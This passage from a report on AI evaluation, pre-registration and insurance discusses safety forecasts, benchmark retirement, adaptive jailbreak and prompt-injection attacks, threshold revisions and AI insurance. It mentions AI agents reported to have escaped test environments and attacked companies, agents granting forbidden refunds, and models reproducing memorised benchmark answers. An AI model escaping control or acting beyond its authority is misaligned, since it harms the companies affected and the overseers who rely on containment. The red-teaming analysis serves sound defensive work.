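To find out why the forecasts were off, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the failure rates already measured in real use, but the replays often didn't. This mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software ran the model differently from the live service, and they have since corrected it.

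The retailer could make the same check before any release. If a replay of Configuration 14 does not reproduce the error rate that monitoring has found for it, the team has little reason to trust a replay of Configuration 15.

Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors that still matter. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been a better basis for a forecast.

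Replaying the retailer's agent is also difficult because a working payment tool would send real money. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 of its employees' coding tasks, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. The imitating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated endings. It mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without these aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of this approach to simulate more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

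Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also made forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those made from OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to base a release decision on.

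### How the forecasts changed after registration

The researchers filed their plan on the Open Science Framework on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release of GPT-5.4, but it was probably a day after. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the registered period for measuring real use, which was to start seven days after release, began on 12 March. The discrepancy hardly matters for the hypotheses, because the researchers filed the plan before the measurement period started.

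It ended on 26 March. On 20 April, the researchers filed an amendment with new forecasts because they had made the simulation more realistic. They kept the categories, hypotheses, measurement period, scoring rule and statistical tests. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

After looking, they found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, and correcting this made that baseline stronger. They had also miscopied the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, registering it as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was.

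The paper's appendix gives the results at all three stages, and the paper's first version includes the number of categories in which simulation had the lower loss. This table shows the average difference in loss per reply, in hundred-thousandths of a unit. A negative number means that simulation had the lower average loss.

| Stage | H1: categories won | H1: average difference | H1: p-value | H2: categories won | H2: average difference | H2: p-value |
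|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.642 | 7 of 9 | −5.8 | 0.135 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.199 | 8 of 9 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.657 | 6 of 9 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The copying error accounts for essentially all of the change in H1 between the second and third rows. Simulation seemed to beat the no-change forecast on average with the wrong figure, though not significantly, but was slightly worse with the correct one.

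For H2, the p-values correspond to 69, 3 and 24 of the 512 possible sign combinations. The improved simulation reduced the p-value from 0.135 to 0.006, and the stronger baseline raised it to 0.047. That is still below the usual limit of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues do not call the result confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Researchers who know the outcomes can look harder for mistakes that hurt their method than for mistakes that help it. There is little reason to suspect this here, since both corrections went against the researchers' own method, but the 0.047 still lacks the protection of a plan fixed in advance. The analysis that gave 0.006 was blind to the outcomes but used a faulty baseline, and the forecasts closest to a real pre-release prediction gave 0.135.

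I would also hesitate to read much into H2 because of the baseline. GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line predicted a failure rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. Non-violent wrongdoing, extremism and sexual content account for nearly all of simulation's advantage.

### What readers learned from the registration

Without the registration, readers would not have known that the comparison with the no-change forecast was the primary one. The researchers could have led with the 92% and left out H1. OpenAI's announcement comes close to this. It says that the company pre-registered its GPT-5.4 predictions and that simulation beat both baselines where rates changed a lot, but it doesn't mention the April amendment or the failure of H1. Readers of the paper can also see that the forecasts changed after the release but the scoring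 rule didn't.

Readers still have to trust the researchers about 21 April, because OpenAI held the conversations throughout. An outside auditor could have provided better evidence by withholding the measured rates from the team until it had filed its final forecasts.

OpenAI also published forecasts for the 11 kinds of disallowed content in its system card of 5 March, though these may differ from the registered ones. They matched the direction of change that Williams and colleagues later measured in only four of the 11 categories. For example, OpenAI forecast a fall in hate from 27 to 20 per 100,000, but Williams and colleagues measured a rise from 18 to 39. The two sources give different rates even for GPT-5.2, so differences in grading or sampling may explain part of the mismatch. Another likely reason is that the card seems to compare a simulation of the new model with real use of the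 old one, which makes any bias in the simulation look like a change in behaviour.

OpenAI has since changed the comparison. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that biases common to both tend to cancel out. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health. It called a change significant if the p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten categories and no real changes, that rule would produce about one false alarm on average. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the typical error was a factor of only 1.2.

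But the company could not say how accurate its GPT-5.5 forecasts had been, because it had changed the simulation so much since April that the old forecasts and the new measurements were no longer comparable. It promised to make validation a priority in future. Improving the method is reasonable, but if a developer changes its measurements after every forecast, its forecasts can never be shown to be wrong. The company could avoid this by keeping the old graders and running them once alongside the new ones on real conversations after the release.

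## Changing the tests as attacks and models improve

OpenAI could no longer make the comparison with its earlier forecasts because it had since improved its simulation. Freezing a test would avoid this problem, but a frozen test gradually becomes less useful, even apart from statistical overfitting. The retailer's agent may come to pass nearly every case, leaving little room to show improvement. The cases may leak into the vendor's training data, or the vendor may withdraw the model that grades the results. Engineers may also block the attacks in the suite but leave the agent vulnerable to slight variations.

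A high pass rate alone is no reason to delete a suite. If an agent passes 99% of the cases, a better agent can score at most one percentage point higher, but a fall to 93% would still be visible. The retailer can keep the suite to detect regressions and build a harder one to measure progress.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming from August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Each task gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the fix. The model writes its own fix, and hidden tests check it. Many tasks in the original 2023 set had faulty tests or unclear descriptions, so OpenAI created the Verified version by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping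 500.

In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

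That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the leading models were already near the practical ceiling.

Some models could solve faulty problems by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

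This is much better evidence for retiring a test than a slowdown in scores, which might only mean that the remaining problems are hard. But OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, where overly strict tests would show up. Overly lenient tests would be among the problems that models passed, so an audit should also sample those.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for now. OpenAI's checks found some contamination there too, though less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. SWE-bench Pro has different problems, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the old series.

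### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Even a new set of attacks can give misleading results if it is fixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, users try to make a model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email.

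The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers usually test a defence on a list of known attacks, or run a generic attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries a message, observes the result and revises the message. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

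The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants. Participants' attacks succeeded in every scenario in the comparison, including those where the fixed attacks had never worked. Old attacks still belong in the regression suite, but a developer who has tuned a defence to them learns little from seeing it block them again.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much that would cost. The retailer also needs to know the cost. A thief wouldn't rent a cluster of processors for a day to obtain one $40 refund, but might do so for a method that works on thousands of orders.

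### Registering the testers

A pass rate in an adversarial test depends on who attacked and how hard they tried. Suppose two vendors each report that attackers defeated their agent in 5% of scenarios, but the first vendor allowed one attempt per scenario and the second allowed 100. The second agent is far more robust. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, attackers given 100 attempts would defeat the first agent in more than 99% of scenarios.

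The retailer cannot register the attacks themselves, because the testers will invent them as they go. It can register the conditions:

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Skill | Two professional security testers and two people from the refunds team, none of whom has worked on the agent |
| Access | The customer chat window, with no view of the prompts or the model's internal scores |
| Knowledge | The returns policy and a general description of the filters |
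| Time | 20 hours each, within one week |
| Budget | $2,000 for computing and for models that help to write attacks |
| Attempts | No limit; software logs every conversation |
| Success | The agent promises a forbidden refund, and a person confirms it |
| Stopping rule | Testing continues for all 80 hours, even after a success |
| Prediction | Three to eight distinct methods succeed, the first after at least five hours |

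The attacks that are possible depend heavily on the attacker's access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, those who see the probabilities behind its answers, and those who see only the answers. Most of the retailer's customers see only the answers, but a dishonest employee might see more. It is also sensible to have a person confirm each apparent success, as Nasr and colleagues did, because an adaptive attacker can find weaknesses in the grader instead of the agent.

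The result might then be that 80 hours of skilled testing produced five attack methods that worked, the first after six hours. This is more useful to an insurer than a 95% pass rate, though the time to the first success will vary a good deal between teams.

Testers also improve with practice. If the same four people attack the March version and then the June version, the June version may look weaker only because they have learned more. The retailer can reduce this bias by keeping the March version available and having two testers start with each version. After a repair, the retailer needs to repeat the attacks that worked and run another adaptive round.

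### When a score falls from 95% to 80%

Suppose that by the following year the agent passes 95% of the retailer's 1,000-case suite. The team keeps 400 cases as a frozen core and replaces the other 600 with harder ones. The next version of the agent scores 80%, and a manager who sees only the two totals concludes that the update made the agent much worse.

To check, the team runs both versions on all the cases, with the same grader:

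| Cases passed | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 400 core cases | 380 | 381 |
| 600 retired cases | 570 | 568 |
| 600 new cases | 421 | 419 |
| **Old test (core and retired)** | **950 (95.0%)** | **949 (94.9%)** |
| **New test (core and new)** | **801 (80.1%)** | **800 (80.0%)** |

The old version also scores 80% on the new test, so the 15-point fall comes from the harder cases. If the two versions get different results on about 10% of the new test's cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their scores extends about 2 points either way. The update may have slightly lowered or raised the score, but by far less than 15 points.

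Even without access to the old model, the team could compare results on the core, which is the reason for keeping one. The new version passed one more core case than the old one had. The core will become less informative with reuse, as any test set does, so the retailer should keep part of it hidden and be suspicious if the core score rises while the score on fresh cases does not.

Examiners in education use shared questions in a similar way to put different exams on one scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of passing depends only on the gap between ability θ and difficulty b:

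ln[p / (1 − p)] = θ − b

If the core has a difficulty of 0, a version that passes 95% of it has an ability of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The same version passes about 70% of the new cases, so their difficulty is 2.94 − ln(0.70/0.30) = 2.10. If a later version passes 80% of the new cases, its ability is ln(0.80/0.20) + 2.10 = 3.48, which corresponds to passing about 97% of the core. The retailer can therefore continue its old chart, even for versions it has never tested on the core.

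This calculation assumes that the cases within each group are equally difficult and that a better agent improves on both groups together. The second assumption would fail if the new cases tested another skill, such as noticing that a buyer and a seller are colluding, and the retailer should then report a separate score. A practical system would also estimate each case's difficulty from many versions, since a link based on one version is unreliable.

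The retailer also needs to convert its acceptance threshold. If it required 90% on the old test, the equivalent on the new one is about 67.5%, because an agent that scored 90% on the old test would pass 90% of the core and about 52.5% of the harder cases. The retailer may well want a higher threshold, but it should decide before it tests the next version.

The team could run both tests on the next few releases to check whether the conversion holds for more than one version. It should register which test's result will determine whether a version is released, because otherwise a version that fails one test could still be released for passing the other.

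### How evaluation choices reorder models

Changing a test can change which model ranks first as well as each model's score. The November 2026 audit *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* measures this by evaluating the same model predictions in different ways. Its main task is extracting facts from documents, such as which company employs a person. The researchers saved the models' predictions for 498 documents, then changed one of three things at a time: the scoring function, the answer key or the decision threshold, which is how confident a model must be in a prediction for it to count as an answer.

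Models were compared by the gap between their scores on facts stated in one sentence and their scores on facts spread over several. In 57 checks covering 21 pairs of models, the order reversed 13 times. Ten reversals came from the decision threshold, three from the answer key and none from the scoring function.

All ten threshold reversals involved the same choice between a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for every model and a cut-off suited to each model, so they are closer to one finding than to ten. F1 fell by 47 to 61 points for one family of models under the fixed cut-off. These models rank their predictions well, but their confidence scores can't be read as ordinary probabilities, so 0.5 has no special meaning for them.

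The clearest reversal caused by changing an answer key was much smaller. Under the original key, one model's gap was 3.1 points larger than another's. Under a corrected key, it was 0.5 points smaller, a difference too small to tell which model's gap was larger. The original key left out many true facts, so a model that found one of them lost points for a correct answer. Like the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, the key penalised some models more than others for good work.

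The scoring function did matter in translation. Switching from BLEU, which counts matching strings of words, to BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, reversed the ranking in 10 of 120 pairs of systems. In programming, stricter tests lowered the pass rate on one benchmark from 83.5% to 76.8% but didn't change the ranking of the three models. When three AI judges compared translations, changing the order of the candidates changed 47% to 63% of their verdicts.

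The reversals are exploratory. The plan the researchers froze on 3 October 2026 fixed the analysis but not all the data, some of which already existed. Of the three comparisons they registered as confirmatory, two held up, and they downgraded the third to preliminary because they had tested a different quantity from the one in the plan. They also predicted a correlation of at least 0.7 between two measures of instability but found −0.96, though six data points are too few to show much about the underlying idea. Another limitation is that many of the models were retrained copies, because the published ones did not reproduce their published scores.

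If one model leads another by more than the total change in their two scores, a change to the test cannot reverse their order. Suppose the retailer is choosing between two vendors, and a new grader changes one agent's score by 2 points and the other's by 3. The total change is 5 points, so the new grader could reverse a 4-point lead but not a 6-point lead.

For models with closer scores, *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* recommends listing every reasonable way to evaluate them beforehand, averaging the results, and declaring a tie if the combined difference is unclear. This method is too cautious. In German-to-English translation, 66% of the ties it declared were between systems that at least one measure could clearly separate. The retailer might prefer to register one measure and publish the others alongside it.

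### When a developer revises its safety thresholds

Developers are most tempted to change a threshold when a result is about to cross it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed dangerous capabilities and the stricter safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

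Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, as it had noted for Opus 4.5. No model had officially crossed the threshold when the company rewrote the policy.

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the revision. First, the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, the political climate was hostile to regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for later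 levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The company also argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

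In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that it broke promises others had relied on and so made it harder for governments and other developers to trust such promises in future. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) note in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the announcement came in the same week as a Pentagon ultimatum over the company's limits on military use, though they found no clear link between the two. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

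If a test cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is reasonable to revise the test or the threshold. Competition, by contrast, gives a company a reason to abandon a burdensome promise even when the test works. Critics can fairly ask why the company did not foresee this pressure in 2023.

A revision rule fixed in advance could have helped with both. It would state what triggers a review, such as two successive models for which the evaluation is inconclusive, and what happens in the meantime. Anthropic has treated some uncertain cases as though the model had crossed the threshold and applied the stricter safeguards, and a written rule would make that the default. Any new threshold would apply only to models that the developer had not yet begun to test, and the developer would publish the latest model's result under both the old and the new wording. If the developer would abandon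 a pause once competitors went ahead, the rule would state what evidence of this it needed and who would judge that evidence, so that people could decide from the start how much to rely on the promise to pause.

Anthropic already does some of this. In March 2025, it committed to re-evaluating its thresholds whenever it adopted a new set of safeguards, and its public log lists every revision. The log is useful because small changes in wording can change a verdict. In April 2026, the company clarified that one threshold refers to a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. The log also includes a minor case from 2024, when Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months. It said the longer interval would prevent rushed tests, which is plausible, but a company that extends a deadline after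 missing it will look as if it is excusing itself.

Specifying the tests themselves remains difficult. Anthropic states in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company could therefore choose which evidence counts after seeing the results. A developer in this position could at least register the evaluations for each model shortly before testing it.

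OpenAI faced a similar problem in August 2026, when preliminary tests of its Astra model could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. On 18 August, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework that contains this threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dates from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. OpenAI had also paused some of its training.

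Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards, so the company evidently did not use the rewrite to avoid that conclusion. But announcing the rewrite between the preliminary and final results was bound to raise that suspicion. OpenAI could have prevented this with a rule that Astra would finish its assessment under the existing wording.

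The retailer can write such a rule in a few lines. Under the rule, it reviews the test suite every six months, or sooner if the agent passes 98% of cases in three releases in a row or an audit finds faults in more than 5% of cases. If a version is already being tested, the team finishes testing it with the old suite and threshold. Before anyone tests the next version, the team scores the current one on the new suite and sets the new threshold, and a manager who is not responsible for the release approves both. The rule is voluntary, so the retailer could break it, but an insurer who holds a copy would notice.

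## How insurers and certifiers test AI systems and revise their methods

An insurer that covers the retailer's agent pays when the agent fails, so it has to estimate how often that will happen and how much it will cost. A car insurer can base these estimates on millions of past claims, but there are few for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re first covered an AI system in 2018, yet its *Insuring Generative AI* still describes the available loss data as limited.

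A record of few claims is also weak evidence of safety. In November 2026, Allianz published a report on why AI losses may lag behind adoption. By the time a customer sues, the vendor may well have replaced the model, so even a good claims history would partly describe systems no longer in use. Insurers therefore have to rely heavily on tests of the system and records of its performance.

### Agreeing the terms before anything fails

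A performance guarantee pays out when a system falls short of a stated result. In one of Munich Re's examples, a vendor guarantees that its software will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If it catches fewer, Munich Re covers the resulting losses. Before the cover starts, the two sides have to agree on the measure, the threshold, the payout, the period over which to count, and who decides whether a transaction was fraudulent.

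Such a guarantee is similar to pre-registration, except that a payment depends on the result. After a bad quarter, the client wants to count more errors and the insurer wants to count fewer, so neither can easily reinterpret the terms alone. The guarantee serves as the acceptance threshold, while the insurer's prediction is reflected only in the premium. If an insurer charges $25,000 for a guarantee that pays $500,000, it presumably thinks the chance of a payout is below 5%. Outsiders cannot tell how far below, because the premium also covers expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty.

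Munich Re sells three kinds of cover under the name aiSure. The first backs a vendor's promises to its customers, as in the fraud example. The second protects a company that relies on its own AI, such as a carmaker whose automated quality control starts to miss too many defects. The third covers lawsuits, for instance against a university whose admissions software allegedly discriminates. A measured threshold is less useful for lawsuits because, as Munich Re acknowledges, the owner of a model that does well on the agreed fairness measure can still lose in court.

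### How Munich Re assesses a system

Munich Re assesses a model in two steps, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company first examines how the client develops the model and looks for possible problems, such as unrepresentative training data, drift, or poor procedures for updates and monitoring. It then uses records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to underperform in future. The premium depends on the model's quality and stability, so a model that scores 96% every month could be cheaper to insure at a 95% threshold than one that averages 97% but swings between 94% and 99%.

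Language models are harder to assess because they do many tasks, often with no single correct answer, and usually depend on a model that another company maintains. Munich Re deals with this mainly by narrowing what it insures. It ties the evaluation to one specified task and wants the developer to restrict the topics and formats the system accepts. Munich Re and the developer define exactly what counts as a false or harmful answer, and the tests must cover the permitted inputs or a representative sample of them. Where the data are too sensitive to share, Munich Re suggests continuous testing with human feedback.

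The insurer and the developer design this evaluation together. If the same test determines both the premium and the payout, the developer has less reason to make it easy, because an easy test lowers the premium but also makes the guarantee less likely to pay out.

### Why drift matters more than sampling error

Suppose, in an invented example, that a vendor's software sorts invoices correctly in 97% of 2,000 test cases. An insurer guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% over the next 1,000 decisions and will pay $500,000 if the software makes more than 50 errors. If errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a payout:

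| True accuracy during the guarantee | Expected errors | Chance of a payout | Average cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 30 | 0.02% | $120 |
| 96.5% | 35 | 0.6% | $2,900 |
| 96% | 40 | 5% | $25,000 |
| 95.5% | 45 | 20% | $100,000 |
| 95% | 50 | 46% | $230,000 |
| 94% | 60 | 90% | $450,000 |

The insurer will pay in about one case in 4,200 if the accuracy stays at 97%, but in one case in five if it falls to 95.5%, which still meets the guarantee on average.

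The original test could also have overstated the accuracy. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 96.2% to 97.7%, and a true accuracy of 96.2% would mean a 2% chance of a payout. Testing 20,000 invoices instead of 2,000 would remove most of this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from an update that the vendor releases the following month.

Now suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the accuracy will slip to 95.5%. Its average cost is

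0.9 × $120 + 0.1 × $100,000 ≈ $10,100

and nearly all of this comes from the possible slip. If the chance of a slip is 20%, the cost roughly doubles. So the price depends mostly on a number that no single test can supply, which is a good reason for Munich Re to ask about updates and monitoring before it estimates anything.

Errors that occur together also raise the price. If a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, for example, the software might misread all of them. With a design effect of 4, the chance of a payout at 97% accuracy rises from 0.02% to roughly 3% or 4%.

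### When the underlying model gets worse

Munich Re expects vendors that build on somebody else's model to meet higher standards of continuous monitoring. If that model gets worse, or Munich Re expects it to, the insurer says it could pause the guarantee, adjust the guarantee's threshold, or adjust the fee.

If performance in the invoice example slipped to 95.5%, the insurer would have to lower the guarantee from 95% to about 93% to restore its original risk. That may be better than cancelling the cover, but the vendor's customers would lose protection against the decline they were worried about. The contract should therefore state what evidence of a decline permits a change, who judges that evidence, and that the new threshold applies only to later decisions.

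Munich Re cites the 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen and colleagues as evidence that models get worse. An insurer has little reason to care whether GPT-4 lost ability or only stopped responding well to old prompts, because the customer loses money either way.

Insurers face a bigger problem when many vendors depend on the same model. Suppose the insurer sells the invoice guarantee to 100 vendors, each with a 10% chance of slipping to 95.5%. If they slip independently, the insurer can expect about two payouts, and rarely many more. If all 100 depend on one model and slip together, there is a 90% chance that none slip, and the insurer will probably pay nothing. There is a 10% chance that all of them slip, and it will then pay about 20 claims, or $10 million. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in reserve when the vendors share a model.

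Insurers most fear a fault in a widely used model, which could bring thousands of claims at once. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. Morgan Lewis' *When a cyber loss has no conventional hacker* (2026) raises the same concern about simultaneous claims in cyber insurance. Testing each client's system separately will not reveal how many would fail together, so an insurer also has to limit how much of its cover depends on any one model.

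### Mosaic, Armilla and other sellers

In February 2026 the Bermudian insurer Mosaic began selling AI vendors up to €15 million of cover based on aiSure. Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026) reports that Mosaic underwrites and markets the policy, while Munich Re provides the technical basis. The policy pays when a system misses an accuracy target the parties agreed beforehand, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*.

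The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* describes the triggers as automatic and "parametric-style". Parametric insurance pays when a measurement such as wind speed crosses a threshold, before anyone assesses the damage. This speeds up payment and reduces disputes, but the measurement may not reflect the size of the loss. The retailer's agent could meet a 95% accuracy target all year and still send one very large payment to a thief. Munich Re itself says that AI insurance suits frequent, small errors that add up to a significant loss.

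Armilla, a start-up, sells standalone AI liability cover for claims by people the AI has harmed. The retailer might need this cover if its agent revealed a customer's address, even in a month when the agent's accuracy was excellent. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker as other sellers. Their limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

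### Excluding AI instead of measuring it

Many insurers can take the simpler option of no longer covering AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use, introduced forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to coverage for products and completed work.

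Insurers can choose whether to use the forms, and Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) says many existing policies still cover losses involving AI. But by September the exclusion was already on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, have also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, according to aicentral. WR Berkley's proposed wording would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusion.

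A blanket AI exclusion treats a company that tests its agent every week the same as one that has never tested it, so it gives companies no financial reason to test. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, criticised broad exclusions for a different reason, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

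On a more hopeful view, exclusions move the risk to specialists, who have to measure it to price it. PYMNTS compares this with cyber insurance a decade ago, when insurers removed hacking from ordinary policies and then built a separate market for it. A similar market could form for errors in a single product, but it is less likely for failures of a shared model, because separate policies do not make the claims any more independent.

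Cyber policies also have gaps. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers began reviewing their wording in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies. Morgan Lewis says a policy may cover a conventional security incident caused by an agent but treat a bad decision within the agent's authority differently. A forbidden refund is such a decision, so the retailer should ask before buying whether the policy covers it.

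### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines certification with insurance. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* names the company's founders as Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the AI safety research organisation METR. The company's standard, also called AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

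To certify an agent, an accredited auditor examines the company's controls and AIUC tests the agent. AIUC then reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a seller of customer-service agents, says the process typically takes four to ten weeks and the certificate lasts 12 months. To keep it, a company needs new technical tests at least every three months.

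The July 2026 requirements, which AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces, call for outside experts to test for five risks on this schedule: harmful answers, answers outside the agent's intended scope, invented facts, misuse of tools, and other risks the customer has defined. The accompanying guidance also calls for simulated attacks at least once a quarter. The requirements set no maximum failure rate, so a buyer has to ask what result counted as a pass.

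They also do not require a new external test after every change. A company has to test changes internally before release if the changes need formal review, but the company itself documents which ones do. If the retailer classified a one-line edit to the system prompt as too minor for review, the edit could reach customers almost three months before an outside tester saw it.

In February 2026, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs became the first to put an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy into effect. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), more than 5,000 adversarial simulations gave insurers the risk profile they needed. The announcement does not include the number of simulations the system failed.

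Even a perfect score would leave much of the price uncertain. The simulations measure how the agent responds to attacks, but the insurer also has to estimate how many attacks there will be and what each failure will cost. If an agent failed none of 5,000 independent simulations, its true failure rate on similar cases could still be about 0.06%. Suppose it then handles a million real conversations. The insurer should allow for 0.6 failures if one conversation in 1,000 involves an attack of this kind, and six if one in 100 does.

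ElevenLabs also shows how hard it is to decide what a certificate applies to. Businesses have deployed more than three million voice agents on its platform, presumably with many different instructions and tools. Testing a few configurations may provide good evidence about the platform's shared safeguards, but much weaker evidence about an agent connected to a customer's own payment system.

### How AIUC revises the standard

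AIUC updates AIUC-1 every quarter and publishes a changelog. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an auditor, says the purpose is to keep up with AI capabilities, new research and real incidents.

Some revisions seem intended to remove overlap between requirements. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, AIUC merged a requirement to document approvals of system changes into one on accountability, and a requirement to share transparency reports into one on transparency policy. Neither change would obviously make an agent harder to certify.

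The release of 15 July 2026 still lists both retired requirements under their old numbers, E007 and E014, and shows where each one went, so a buyer can match an older audit report to the current text. The July release also covers risks specific to agents. For example, companies have to guard against agents leaking passwords, and the guidance suggests giving each agent its own identity and limiting the permissions it can inherit from other agents.

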